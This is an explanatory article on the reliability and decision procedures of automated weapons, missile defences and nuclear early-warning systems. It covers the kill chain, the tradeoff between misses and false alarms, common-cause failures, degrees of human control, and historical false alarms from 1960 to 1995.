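# Reliability and decision procedures of automated weapons and missile defence systems

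## What automated weapons and missile defences do, and what counts as failure

In an automated weapon, a computer carries out some or all of the steps between noticing a target and firing at it. Missile defences are the largest automated weapons. They are networks of satellites, radars, computers and interceptors (missiles that destroy other missiles) designed to stop an attack in flight. Early-warning networks use many of the same sensors but only report attacks, and national leaders decide how to respond.

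At least 89 countries own automatic air defences, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a report by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. They automate these systems for speed. Britain's Rapier missile system took six seconds from detecting a target to launching, which left a person time only to agree or object. Armed forces can rarely test such a system under full battle conditions before they need it, so they have to judge from partial evidence how often it will work, and then settle how much of the decision to fire they can leave to it.

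### From SAGE to Golden Dome

Engineers at Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invented the first automatic air defence, the Mark 56, during the Second World War. SAGE (the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment) extended the idea to a whole continent in the late 1950s. Its computers combined reports from radars around the edge of the United States into tracks of approaching aircraft and showed operators which defences were in range, and the operators gave the order. Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, writes in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that SAGE could later also send updates straight to the weapons, with no person in between.

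SAGE watched for bombers. To detect missiles, the US Air Force began building the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System in 1958. It was fully working by January 1964, with its main radar stations in Greenland, Alaska and Yorkshire. Newer radars in the same three places still warn of missile attacks and also track targets for missile defence.

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a shield against Soviet missiles, but the United States never deployed the shield. The US Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), a memoir by an army psychologist who worked on the system over more than 35 years. Patriot is a mobile system designed to defend against aircraft and later upgraded to defend against short-range ballistic missiles as well. The US Navy introduced Aegis, which links a warship's radar,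 computers and missiles, in the same decade.

The Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) is the only system the United States has deployed to protect its mainland from intercontinental missiles. The George W. Bush administration rushed it into service to meet a 2004 deadline. It has 44 interceptors, 40 in Alaska and four in California. Lockheed Martin is developing a new interceptor for it, but motor problems have delayed the work by 18 months, according to Novelly's *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (2026). An executive order in January 2025 started Golden Dome, a far larger system now under construction, according to CSIS's *Golden Dome One Year In* (2026), the transcript of a discussion at a Washington research institute.

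### One missile, from launch to assessment

An intercontinental missile flies in three phases. The durations given here come from the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2022, revised 2025). In the boost phase, the engines burn for three to five minutes. The bright exhaust is easy to detect, but the defender has to be close by and act very quickly. The midcourse phase begins when the last engine stops. For a missile from North Korea to the continental United States, it lasts about 20 to 30 minutes, during which the warhead coasts through space among spent rocket parts and perhaps decoys. A balloon and a warhead follow the same path there because there is almost no air to slow them. In the terminal phase, which starts at an altitude of about 100 kilometres, the air begins to slow the falling objects. This phase lasts less than a minute, so an interceptor must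 be based very near whatever it protects.

Suppose North Korea fires one such missile and GMD tries to stop it. Infrared satellites and forward radars *detect* the launch within a minute. Large radars further back then *track* the objects, using their successive positions to work out a path. The path indicates a likely target and the points where an interceptor could meet the missile.

Next, a person or machine has to *classify* what the radars are following. For a midcourse defence this mostly means discrimination, telling the warhead from decoys and debris. Two radars specialise in this. The interceptor's kill vehicle, the homing body that separates from the booster rocket, also carries an infrared sensor. The kill vehicle's computer compares the sensor's readings with a stored description of how a warhead should look. It has little time to do so, because the objects appear as points of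 light about a minute before impact and the sensor cannot resolve their shapes until the last few seconds.

The crew has to *decide* whether to fire well before that. In the sequence the physicists describe, interceptors leave their silos on tracking data, and the sorting of warhead from decoys continues while they fly. CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System* explains that software merges the sensor data into one picture, reports which interceptors are ready, and relays new target data to an interceptor after launch. To *engage*, the kill vehicle steers into the path of the object it has selected and destroys it by colliding with it.

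Finally, the defenders *assess* the result, using a radar in Alaska and a set of infrared detectors on commercial satellites to look for signs of a hit. The satellite detectors record a flash and might distinguish the destruction of a heavy warhead from that of a light balloon, but the American Physical Society panel doubted that they could tell a warhead from a piece of the booster. If the assessment is wrong, the crew either fires more interceptors at wreckage or stops firing while the warhead is still on its way.

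Soldiers call this sequence a kill chain, and much smaller weapons follow it too. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships at close range, detects an object, tracks it and classifies it by simple criteria. The object must be coming closer, its predicted path must end at the ship, and its speed must lie between two preset limits. If several objects qualify, such guns generally engage the most imminent threat first. Longer-range air defences often add identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query that friendly aircraft are meant to answer. IFF can only confirm friends, because an aircraft that does not answer may be an enemy or a friendly aircraft with a broken transmitter.

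Defence systems have less time to react when the enemy fires from closer range. Active protection systems, which shoot down rockets and missiles aimed at armoured vehicles, have the least time. According to figures SIPRI collected, one that needs 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy fires from at least 400 metres away. With a reaction time of half a millisecond, the minimum distance falls to ten metres.

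### Reliability, misses and false alarms

Reliability is the probability that a system does what is required of it, under stated conditions, for a stated time. People often quote the probability without the conditions, and much of the argument about missile defence starts with that omission. The Pentagon's testing office concluded that GMD, with all its sensors working, has shown that it can defend the country against "a small number of ballistic missile threats employing simple countermeasures". The physicists' panel concluded that nobody should expect GMD to protect reliably against more than the simplest attacks. These findings are nearly the same, and they sound opposed only when a reader leaves out the conditions about the number of missiles and their countermeasures.

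Patriot's designers adapted the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, an anti-missile system that the United States ran briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to intercept a nuclear salvo at the edge of space, where little else flies and where its owners would have accepted almost any risk. Patriot works lower down, among friendly and civilian aircraft. Hawley judged that this logic was too brittle for the new setting, meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

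A system can fail in two ways. It misses when it fails to report or stop a real attack or hostile target, and it gives a false alarm when it reports one that does not exist.

For a given sensor, fewer misses mean more false alarms. To see why, imagine that a computer gives every object a score for how much it resembles a missile, and draw the scores along a horizontal line. Harmless objects form a hump on the left, centred on 40. Real missiles form a hump on the right, centred on 60. The humps overlap in the middle, because some aircraft look rather like missiles and some missiles look rather like aircraft. Now draw a vertical line, the threshold: the system reports everything to its right and ignores everything to its left. The part of the missile hump left of the line is the misses, and the part of the harmless hump right of the line is the false alarms. If both humps are bell curves with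 a standard deviation of 10, three positions of the line give these results:

| Threshold | Real missiles missed | Harmless objects reported |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2% | 50% |
| 50 | 16% | 16% |
| 60 | 50% | 2% |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the defender has to make the two distributions of sensor readings overlap less, by using a sharper sensor or adding one that measures something different. The attacker can make them overlap more again. An aluminised balloon can give much the same radar and infrared signals as a warhead, and the attacker can also hide the warhead inside a balloon so that it looks like a decoy.

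The right threshold for engaging a target depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. Phalanx crews can adjust the speed limits by hand, and a wider range includes more kinds of missile but also more objects that are not missiles. On ships, Phalanx can also fire at fast attack boats, while the land version, Centurion, engages only incoming projectiles. SIPRI attributed this difference mainly to the higher risk on land of hitting the wrong target or bystanders.

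### When backups fail together

Backups are less useful when they share a common cause of failure, a single fault that disables several components at once. If two radars are each out of service 10% of the time and their failures are independent, meaning that a fault in one makes a fault in the other no more likely, both are out together 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If half of each radar's downtime instead comes from cuts in a shared power line, each is still out 10% of the time, but both are out together at least 5% of the time. Testing either radar alone would not reveal the problem, and with a third radar on the same line, all three would still be out together at least 5% of the time.

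Interceptors are vulnerable to the same problem. Firing several at one target helps if they fail for unrelated reasons, but the American Physical Society panel pointed out that it does not help if they share a design flaw or the system has picked out the wrong object. An enemy can also deliberately create a common cause of failure. A one-megaton nuclear explosion 400 kilometres up would leave a region of electrically charged gas more than 400 kilometres across. The long-range tracking radars that GMD depends on could not follow anything inside or behind that region, so all the radars looking through it would lose their targets at the same time.

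### Reliable, safe, or simply untested

A weapon is reliable if it does what its users require, and safe if it does not do serious harm that they never intended. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, radar interference caused a Patriot unit to track a missile that did not exist. An interceptor searched for the missile and hit a US Navy F-18. The launcher, the interceptor and its homing sensor had all worked. The US Air Force, which had authority over the Patriot units, then forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The order made pilots safer. But ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission, and in Hawley's view the order effectively removed Patriot from combat, though luckily no more missiles came.

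A weapon may also be reliable when nobody has enough evidence to know it. The Pentagon installed most GMD interceptors before any interceptor of the same design had hit a target in a test. Those interceptors had some probability of working, but the Pentagon had very little evidence of what it was. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, treat this kind of assessment as a separate research problem, and one of their aims is to get engineers to design systems that others can assess. A commander who knows that an interceptor hits six times in ten can work out how many to fire, but one who has only the maker's estimate cannot tell whether four would be enough.

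### Who gives the order

People can take part in the chain to different degrees, usually described as being in, on or out of "the loop". Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, gave definitions that are still common. A human-in-the-loop weapon fires only on a person's command. A human-on-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires by itself while a person watches and can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires without any human input. If the operator does nothing, an on-the-loop weapon fires, whereas an in-the-loop weapon does not.

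Many systems can run in either semi-automatic or automatic mode, so how much control a person has depends on which mode the crew has set. A Patriot in semi-automatic mode fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, because a ballistic missile engagement is too complex and quick for a person to take part in directly. Both Patriot and Aegis can return quickly to human control, which Work considers especially important when friendly aircraft are in the same airspace. The navy reserves the fully automatic mode of Aegis for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles.

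The boundaries are also disputed. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defences, distinguishes five levels of control and places a weapon that picks its own target and then waits for approval *on* the loop. By the Human Rights Watch definition, the same weapon is *in* the loop. The study takes the stricter view because, when a system runs at machine speed, approval can become in practice a time-limited veto. Human Rights Watch similarly counted a weapon as fully autonomous if human supervision was too limited to mean much. States have no agreed legal definition, and Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) note in *Meaningful Human Command* that most of the literature now treats autonomy as a spectrum.

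Even in a simple case, whether a human is in the loop can depend on where the loop ends. *Principles into Practice* gives the example of the AMRAAM, a radar-guided missile that fighter pilots fire at other aircraft. The pilot finds a target on the aircraft's radar, judges it hostile and launches the missile. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the target and steers to it. A human is in the loop if it ends at launch, but not if it ends at impact.

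## How early-warning systems raise false alarms

Early-warning systems detect a missile by the heat of its engines and, some minutes later, by the radio waves that bounce off its body. Other things produce similar heat or echoes, so operators deal with false alarms constantly. They dismiss almost all of them within minutes, but in a few cases bomber crews have gone to their aircraft to start the engines.

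### What satellites and radars measure

Infrared satellites detect the heat of missile launches. In the American system, computers compare satellite readings with the infrared signatures of earlier launches, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, an inquiry by two senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). Some natural events in the air and on the ground have similar signatures. The senators called it a continuing problem to make the system sensitive enough to detect every launch without overwhelming its staff.

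The US Defense Support Program satellites, which first flew in 1970, looked down on the whole face of the Earth. Forden explains in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that Soviet engineers chose instead to have their satellites look sideways at the Earth's edge. From that angle, a missile stood out against black space once it had climbed eight to sixteen kilometres, and sunlight reflected from clouds or snow had to pass through a great deal of air before it reached the sensor.

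Radars locate a solid object by timing the echoes of radio pulses, whether or not its engine is running. They cannot detect objects below the horizon, so they pick up an intercontinental missile later than satellites do. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, puts the warning time at 25 to 30 minutes for the satellites and about 15 for the northern radars. For missiles launched from submarines near the American coast, an early radar network gave only three to seven minutes.

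The United States wants both infrared satellites and radars to detect an attack before it treats the attack as real, a rule called dual phenomenology. Sunlight on a cloud can look like rocket exhaust to an infrared sensor, but radar will not show an object on a missile's path. A dead satellite returns a radar echo, but no infrared sensor will have detected a matching launch. Because different things cause false alarms in the two kinds of sensor, both seldom give one at the same time. The drawback is that nearly half the satellites' warning time has passed before the northern radars can confirm an intercontinental attack.

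### How a report reaches a command post

In 1980, four American command posts watched for an attack. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, ran the main one inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, had one in Nebraska. The third was in the Pentagon, and the fourth, its backup, was at Fort Ritchie in Maryland.

The satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, sent their data directly to all four posts. The other radars sent theirs only to NORAD, which analysed the data and passed on the results. An officer in Nebraska could therefore check NORAD's count of submarine-launched missiles against the sensor data, but had to rely on NORAD's account of what the northern radars had detected.

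NORAD also sent the other posts a constant stream of filler messages to show that the lines were working. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles.

When a report looked ambiguous, duty officers at the four posts conferred by telephone, at the lowest of three levels of conference. Hart and Goldwater published the counts:

| | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
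|---|---|---|
| Routine conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Conferences on possible threats to North America | 78 | 69 |

Real missiles set off some of these alarms. In *False Missile Alerts*, a 1980 memo to President Jimmy Carter, Defense Secretary Harold Brown put the number of Soviet test launches at 50 to 60 a year.

The routine conferences all began with something a sensor had picked up, or with a change in the sensors themselves. NORAD staff thought that computers or communications equipment sent out false information only two or three times a year. Nobody had kept records of those faults before June 1980, so that figure is a guess. Yet in those eighteen months, faults in the computer system caused two of the four alarms that reached the second level of conference, which brings in senior commanders. Real objects caused the other two. No alarm reached the third level, which brings in the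 president.

### Real objects that look like missiles

On 5 October 1960 a new early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported dozens of Soviet missiles when it picked up the Moon rising over Norway. The false alarm put NORAD on its highest alert, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, though staff soon understood the mistake. A radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return. An echo from the Moon takes about two and a half seconds, and the radar has sent more pulses by then. If a computer matches the echo to one of those later pulses, it will place the object far too close.

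Falling space debris also caused false alarms. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. One of three radars on the West Coast had reported, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile that would land about 280 kilometres off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), he described wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The duty officer considered bringing in Brzezinski and Brown, but no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The object was a rocket body about to fall out of orbit. A few weeks earlier, another radar had reported a high-confidence track that also turned out to be falling debris. Both radars were working properly, but high confidence in their measurements did not establish that the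 objects were missiles.

In March 1980 a Soviet submarine exercise that included four missile launches near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, caused a false alarm. Early in a flight the sensors can predict only a range of possible landing points, called a threat fan, and one missile's fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, when the staff had worked out that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. By then Strategic Air Command had changed its readiness and the president's airborne command post had begun to roll.

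The Soviet satellites raised their best-known false alarm shortly after midnight, Moscow time, on 26 September 1983, when the system reported several missile launches from the United States. The sun, a satellite and the American missile fields had lined up so that high clouds reflected as much sunlight as possible towards the sensor. The satellites were meant to avoid this by viewing the fields from the side, but the system had been in service for only about a year, and the alignment may never have occurred before. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the bunker monitoring the satellites, refused to pass the alarm up. He later explained that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles."

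Petrov was right, but his reasoning depended on the false alarm being small. His superiors had repeatedly said that an American strike would be massive, so a warning of only five missiles did not fit. Forden thinks that if the glint had produced hundreds of reports, the Soviet Union might have launched by mistake. The Soviet Union later put warning satellites into geostationary orbit, where they stay above one point on the Equator, apparently to get a second view of the same missile fields. Clouds that dazzle one satellite are unlikely to dazzle another viewing them from a different angle.

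On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar raised a false alarm over a research rocket. Norwegian and American scientists had launched the large rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It climbed to nearly 1,500 kilometres, heading away from Russia, and notice of the launch had gone out beforehand. Russian radar crews thought it looked like a Trident missile from an American submarine, on a path suited to exploding a warhead high up and blinding their radars. The next day, President Boris Yeltsin said he had activated his nuclear briefcase, the device for consulting his military advisers, for the first time.

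Forden writes that Russia was poised for a few moments to launch a full-scale attack. He also writes that Yeltsin's display must have shown no massive attack on its way, because Russian satellites still watched the American missile fields around the clock, which makes the first claim hard to accept. The satellites watched silos on land, so they could show that no large attack was following the rocket, but not that the rocket itself was harmless. Five years later the satellites were a weaker safeguard. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) warned in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that Russia's warning radars and satellites were breaking down.

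### 9 November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

In 1979 NORAD was testing software on the same computers that handled live warnings. It had asked for a separate test system but had not received the money. By Forden's account, a simulated Soviet attack got from the test software into the live warning display shortly before nine in the morning on 9 November. NORAD's computers then automatically forwarded it to the other command posts.

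*A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes a false alarm in which a simulated strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles appeared at four command posts. The attack was convincing because its designers had made it realistic for training.

Sources differ on how many missiles the screens showed. Brown told Carter in a memo, which Odom forwarded to Brzezinski, that NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way (Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*). A later posting by the National Security Archive gives the number as 1,400. Both figures may be right, since Brown's covers only submarine-launched missiles.

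At least ten fighters and the president's emergency airborne command post took off, the latter without the president aboard. Accounts differ on what the nuclear forces did. Forden, Podvig and Postol describe missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs, and Wright adds that bomber crews went to their aircraft. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. The missile crews may have received a preliminary warning without an order, which would fit Brown's account, but the report about the bomber crews contradicts it. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the military's records, but he also had a reason to reassure the president.

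Within a minute, officers in Nebraska and at the Pentagon noticed that data coming straight from the sensors did not match NORAD's display. The satellites and radars were working normally, and the satellites had seen no launches and the radars no submarine missiles. In less than six minutes the officers had judged the attack false. The Archive's later posting states that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, which is inconsistent with Brown's timetable.

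According to the Archive's 2012 account, test software had passed into the live display in a way nobody could explain. The account describes newspaper reports that somebody had loaded the wrong tape as a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that staff could not reproduce the failure. Four months afterwards, the command still did not know whether a person, a computer or both were at fault.

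Brown assured Carter that the error could not happen again because a new rule barred anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that test data then entered the live system as real data twice more. On 5 March 1980 a computer at a new radar site on the West Coast treated a simulated target as real, and on 6 March an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. Staff recognised both errors at once and no forces reacted. Everyone involved in the 6 March test had received 72 hours' notice of it, which helped them to recognise the test data.

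NORAD moved testing to a separate building, which opened in September 1980 and cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

### 3 and 6 June 1980: false counts in the filler messages

The next fault first appeared on 28 May 1980, for six seconds. Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles and Fort Ritchie's showed 9,000. Nobody raised an alert, and NORAD began a technical investigation.

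At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, the Nebraska screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), which Brown sent to Carter that week, puts the new count at 200. Officers called NORAD, whose staff said they had no sign of a launch. In less than two minutes, Strategic Air Command nevertheless ordered its alert crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. Its duty officer had instructions to do this on any indication of an attack, because bombers still on the ground when an attack is confirmed may not escape. The screen then cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board.

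Six minutes after the first false count, the Nebraska screen showed a count of 2,020 intercontinental missiles, supposedly from the northern radars. After twelve minutes the Pentagon's screen, which had been clear, showed 200 missiles. The Pentagon duty officer called a conference. Shortly afterwards a display showed 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had supposedly landed.

By this time, according to Hart and Goldwater, every command post was sure the data were false. The Pentagon's duty officer still raised the conference to the second level, to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. That step set off further precautions. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD confirmed there was no attack, and stayed up for hours. The president's airborne command post had already taxied into take-off position, according to a fact sheet that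 Brzezinski (1980) sent to the Pentagon. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false count, and Strategic Air Command stood down a minute later.

NORAD installed a program to catch the error if it came back, then ran the computers as they had been on 3 June to try to reproduce it. At 3:38 p.m. on 6 June the false counts returned, and the new program did not stop them. Crews started their engines again. This time the Pentagon called a conference within two minutes and NORAD immediately dismissed the counts, but Strategic Air Command took 17 minutes to end its alert. GAO lists a second-level conference for that day, but according to the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, the staff had dealt with the alarm below that level.

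These are the counts that Brown reported for the three incidents. A dash means that Brown gave no false count for that post.

| Date | Strategic Air Command | Pentagon | Fort Ritchie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020 | – | 9,000 |
| 3 June | 2, then 200, later 2,020 | 200 | – |
| 6 June | 2,000 | 6 | 2,020 |

Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in the equipment that turned NORAD's results into messages. The chip was randomly replacing some of the zeros in the filler messages with 2s. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route, so it showed no errors, and NORAD had no display of the messages it was sending to the other command posts.

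The suspect chip does not fully explain the false readings. Random 2s can produce 200 or 2,020, but not the 9,000 at Fort Ritchie or the 6 at the Pentagon. Brown also told Carter in July that NORAD could not make the chip fail again in tests. Ford Aerospace, a contractor that analysed the June failures with help from NORAD's engineers, still concluded that the chip had caused them.

The most useful repairs could be made without identifying the faulty chip. NORAD changed the filler messages to a format with no space for missile counts. It added error checks on outgoing messages and a screen that showed its own staff what the other posts were receiving. In most circumstances, Strategic Air Command's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before sending crews to their aircraft. A permanently open telephone line joined the posts. For the time being, NORAD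 also switched to its backup computer, whose completely different hardware and software made it less likely to have the same fault.

Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war in June 1980. In 1985 testimony about the false warnings, GAO officials said that American forces "came uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators' judgement fits the record better. On 3 June the crews started their engines but did not taxi, and launching a nuclear attack would have taken many further steps by senior leaders. The senators did question whether the staff could have recognised a real attack if false data had arrived just before it.

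### Which night was the call to Brzezinski?

In a memoir, Robert Gates, who had worked on Carter's National Security Council staff, told a now-famous story from these years. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems had detected nothing. Gates blamed exercise tapes, so the National Security Archive dated the calls to 9 November 1979.

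The hour of the call does not fit that alarm, which by Forden's account began shortly before nine in the morning. Kimball (2019) dates the call to 3 June 1980, when the false counts began at about 2:26 a.m. and the last conference ended just before three. The numbers also fit June quite well, since the count on the screens went from 200 to 2,020. Odom was certainly on the line that night, and called the experience "eerie". The documented night call of October 1979 is a weaker candidate, because Odom's memo shows that nobody connected Brzezinski to it.

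June 1980 is therefore the more likely date, and Gates or Brzezinski probably confused its cause with that of the November alarm. The date remains uncertain because the evidence is Gates's retelling of what Brzezinski remembered.

### Why several screens can repeat one mistake

Command posts that rely on the same source can all show the same false warning. Suppose officers at three posts see the same 200 missiles on their screens and telephone each other to confirm the warning. If all three screens show a message from NORAD, the officers have only one report between them, and any mistake made before NORAD sends it will appear on every screen. Their agreement shows only that the communication lines are working. This is a common-cause failure, like the radars on a shared power line, but it is harder to notice because the screens show plausible data instead of going blank as they would in a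 power cut.

The two errors entered the message path at different points. In November 1979 the simulated attack entered before the data reached NORAD's display, so NORAD and the other command posts saw the same picture. In June 1980 the chip randomly corrupted messages on their way out of NORAD, so the posts saw different numbers. Hart and Goldwater found that officers had distrusted the data because the sensors showed nothing, the counts followed no logical pattern, and the posts disagreed. If the chip had sent the same plausible number to every post, only the sensors would have revealed the error.

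The best protection in both years was the direct line from the sensors, which bypassed NORAD's computers, but it did not cover every sensor. When the screen in Nebraska showed the northern radars detecting 2,020 missiles, officers there could not check with those radars directly. They could only check the satellite data or telephone NORAD.

The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that a false alarm could have turned out much worse during a Soviet missile test, when the sensors might also have detected a real missile. If there were 60 test flights a year, each lasting about half an hour, a Soviet missile would be in the air for 30 of the year's 8,760 hours. A false alarm at a random moment would coincide with a test about once in 300 times. The odds would rise in a crisis if either side held more exercises, and officers would be more likely to believe what they saw.

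The Space-Based Infrared System has since replaced the satellites used in 1980. In 2025 the US Space Force was developing its successor and new ground software, called FORGE, to process the data. The Space Development Agency, a Pentagon office, has also begun to put infrared satellites into low orbits to follow missiles after their engines stop. More satellites give more viewing angles, which helps avoid false alarms from glints like the one in 1983. But they all measure infrared light, so radar is still needed as a separate check. If every command post relies on the same software to combine the satellites' reports, a fault in that software can still make the same false attack appear at all of them.

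## How commanders decide whether an alarm is real

Sensors and computers can report a missile attack, but officers have to judge whether the report is true. In the United States they do this in a series of telephone conferences, each of which brings in more senior people and allows more drastic steps. In the last one, the president can choose to fire nuclear missiles before any enemy warhead has landed, a policy known as launch on warning.

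### From duty officers to the president

Hart and Goldwater described the three conferences as they stood in 1980:

| Conference | Who joined | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the four command posts | Officers compared data, and bomber crews could start their engines |
| Threat assessment | Senior commanders, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Steps to help forces survive, such as sending up airborne command posts |
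| Missile attack | The president and all senior advisers | A decision whether to fire |

At the end of a missile display conference, NORAD's commander judged whether the data showed a threat to North America. If there might be a threat, senior commanders joined a threat assessment conference to work out what kind it was. NORAD also stated how confident it was in the warning. If its confidence was medium or high, the threat assessment conference immediately became a missile attack conference.

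Few alarms led to higher-level conferences. According to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), American officers held between 43 and 255 missile display conferences a year from 1977 to 1983, excluding routine ones, and either two threat assessment conferences or none each year. Barrett and colleagues knew of no American missile attack conference. Staff have only rehearsed such conferences, in no-notice exercises called Ivory Item that the National Security Archive has documented.

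The conference names have since changed. A 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, the successor to Strategic Air Command, refers to a National Event conference and a National Threat conference, but still relies on checking satellite and radar data against each other (Hayes, 2026, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*).

### How many minutes remain

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, drew up a timetable for a Russian attack with land-based missiles. These are the main steps in Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*:

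| Minutes after launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the missiles' exhaust |
| 4 | NORAD and Strategic Command report no, medium or high confidence in the warning |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff call the president and any advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the possible responses |
| 10–15 | Radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
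| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president gives an order and proves his or her identity with a code, and the Pentagon sends the order out |
| 20–27 | Crews check the order and fire the land-based missiles |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

The president has at most seven minutes to think, and hears the options for a nuclear response before the radars have confirmed the attack. If the radars detect the missiles only at minute 15, the president has two minutes left to weigh the radar evidence alongside the earlier warning. Advisers may not help much. Blair notes that some don't join the call in time, and that the others just listen unless the president asks for their views.

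A submarine close to the coast leaves far less time. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, estimated how long leaders would have between a usable warning and the last moment for an organised counter-attack. Barrett and colleagues reused their best guesses, which are rounded here to whole minutes:

| Attack | If leaders wait for both satellites and radars | If one kind of sensor is enough |
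|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles fired at the United States | 15 | 20 |
| Submarine missiles fired at the United States | 0 | 3 |
| Land-based missiles fired at Russia | 11 | 16 |
| Submarine missiles fired at Russia | 0 | 0 |

Some authors use "launch on warning" only for launching after one kind of sensor detects an attack, and call it "launch under attack" when a second kind must confirm the detection. If the attack comes from a nearby submarine, waiting for that confirmation takes all the available time. Leaders then have to act on one kind of sensor or accept that some of their missiles will be destroyed in their silos.

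### The odds that an alarm is real

A sensor that detects 99% of attacks does not give alarms that are 99% likely to be true. How likely an alarm is to be true also depends on how often attacks happen and how often the sensor gives a false alarm:

odds that an alarm is real = (attacks per year × chance of detecting an attack) ÷ (false alarms per year)

Suppose a country expects one nuclear attack in 1,000 years, and its satellites would detect 99% of attacks but give one serious false alarm a year. The odds that a serious alarm is real are then 0.001 × 0.99 ÷ 1, or about 1 in 1,000. Officers could not distinguish a real alarm from a false one using the satellite display alone.

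If the system also had a radar that, like the satellite, detected 99% of attacks and gave a matching false report in only one of every 1,000 satellite false alarms, real attacks and false alarms would each produce a report from both sensors about once in 1,000 years. A report from both sensors would therefore have about a 50% chance of being real.

A crisis changes the result even if the sensors stay the same. If the attack rate rises to one in ten years, real double reports become a hundred times as frequent, while false ones stay as rare as before. The probability that the same two reports come from a real attack is then about 99%. An attack during the crisis may still be unlikely, since the chance of one in any given fortnight is about 0.4%. The double report is convincing because a false one in the same fortnight is far less likely, at about 1 in 26,000.

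Officers judge an alarm partly by how likely an attack seemed beforehand, though they don't calculate a probability. Wright notes that relations with Moscow were fairly calm in November 1979, so the staff were somewhat sceptical of the warning from the start. The same warning would have been harder to dismiss if relations had been worse.

The calculation assumes that the two sensors fail independently, and a common-cause failure would undermine it. The physicist Ashton Carter, who later became defense secretary, made this point in 1987, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2018). The table shows how quickly the evidence weakens as more of the satellites' false alarms come with a matching radar report, for example because one computer processes both sets of data:

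| Satellite false alarms with a matching radar report | Probability of a real attack, normal times | Probability of a real attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in 20 | 2% | 66% |
| All | 0.1% | 9% |

In the last row, the radar adds nothing. Engineers would find it hard to distinguish the first two rows by experience, because at one false alarm a year, even the system with the worse figure would take about a century to produce its first coincidence.

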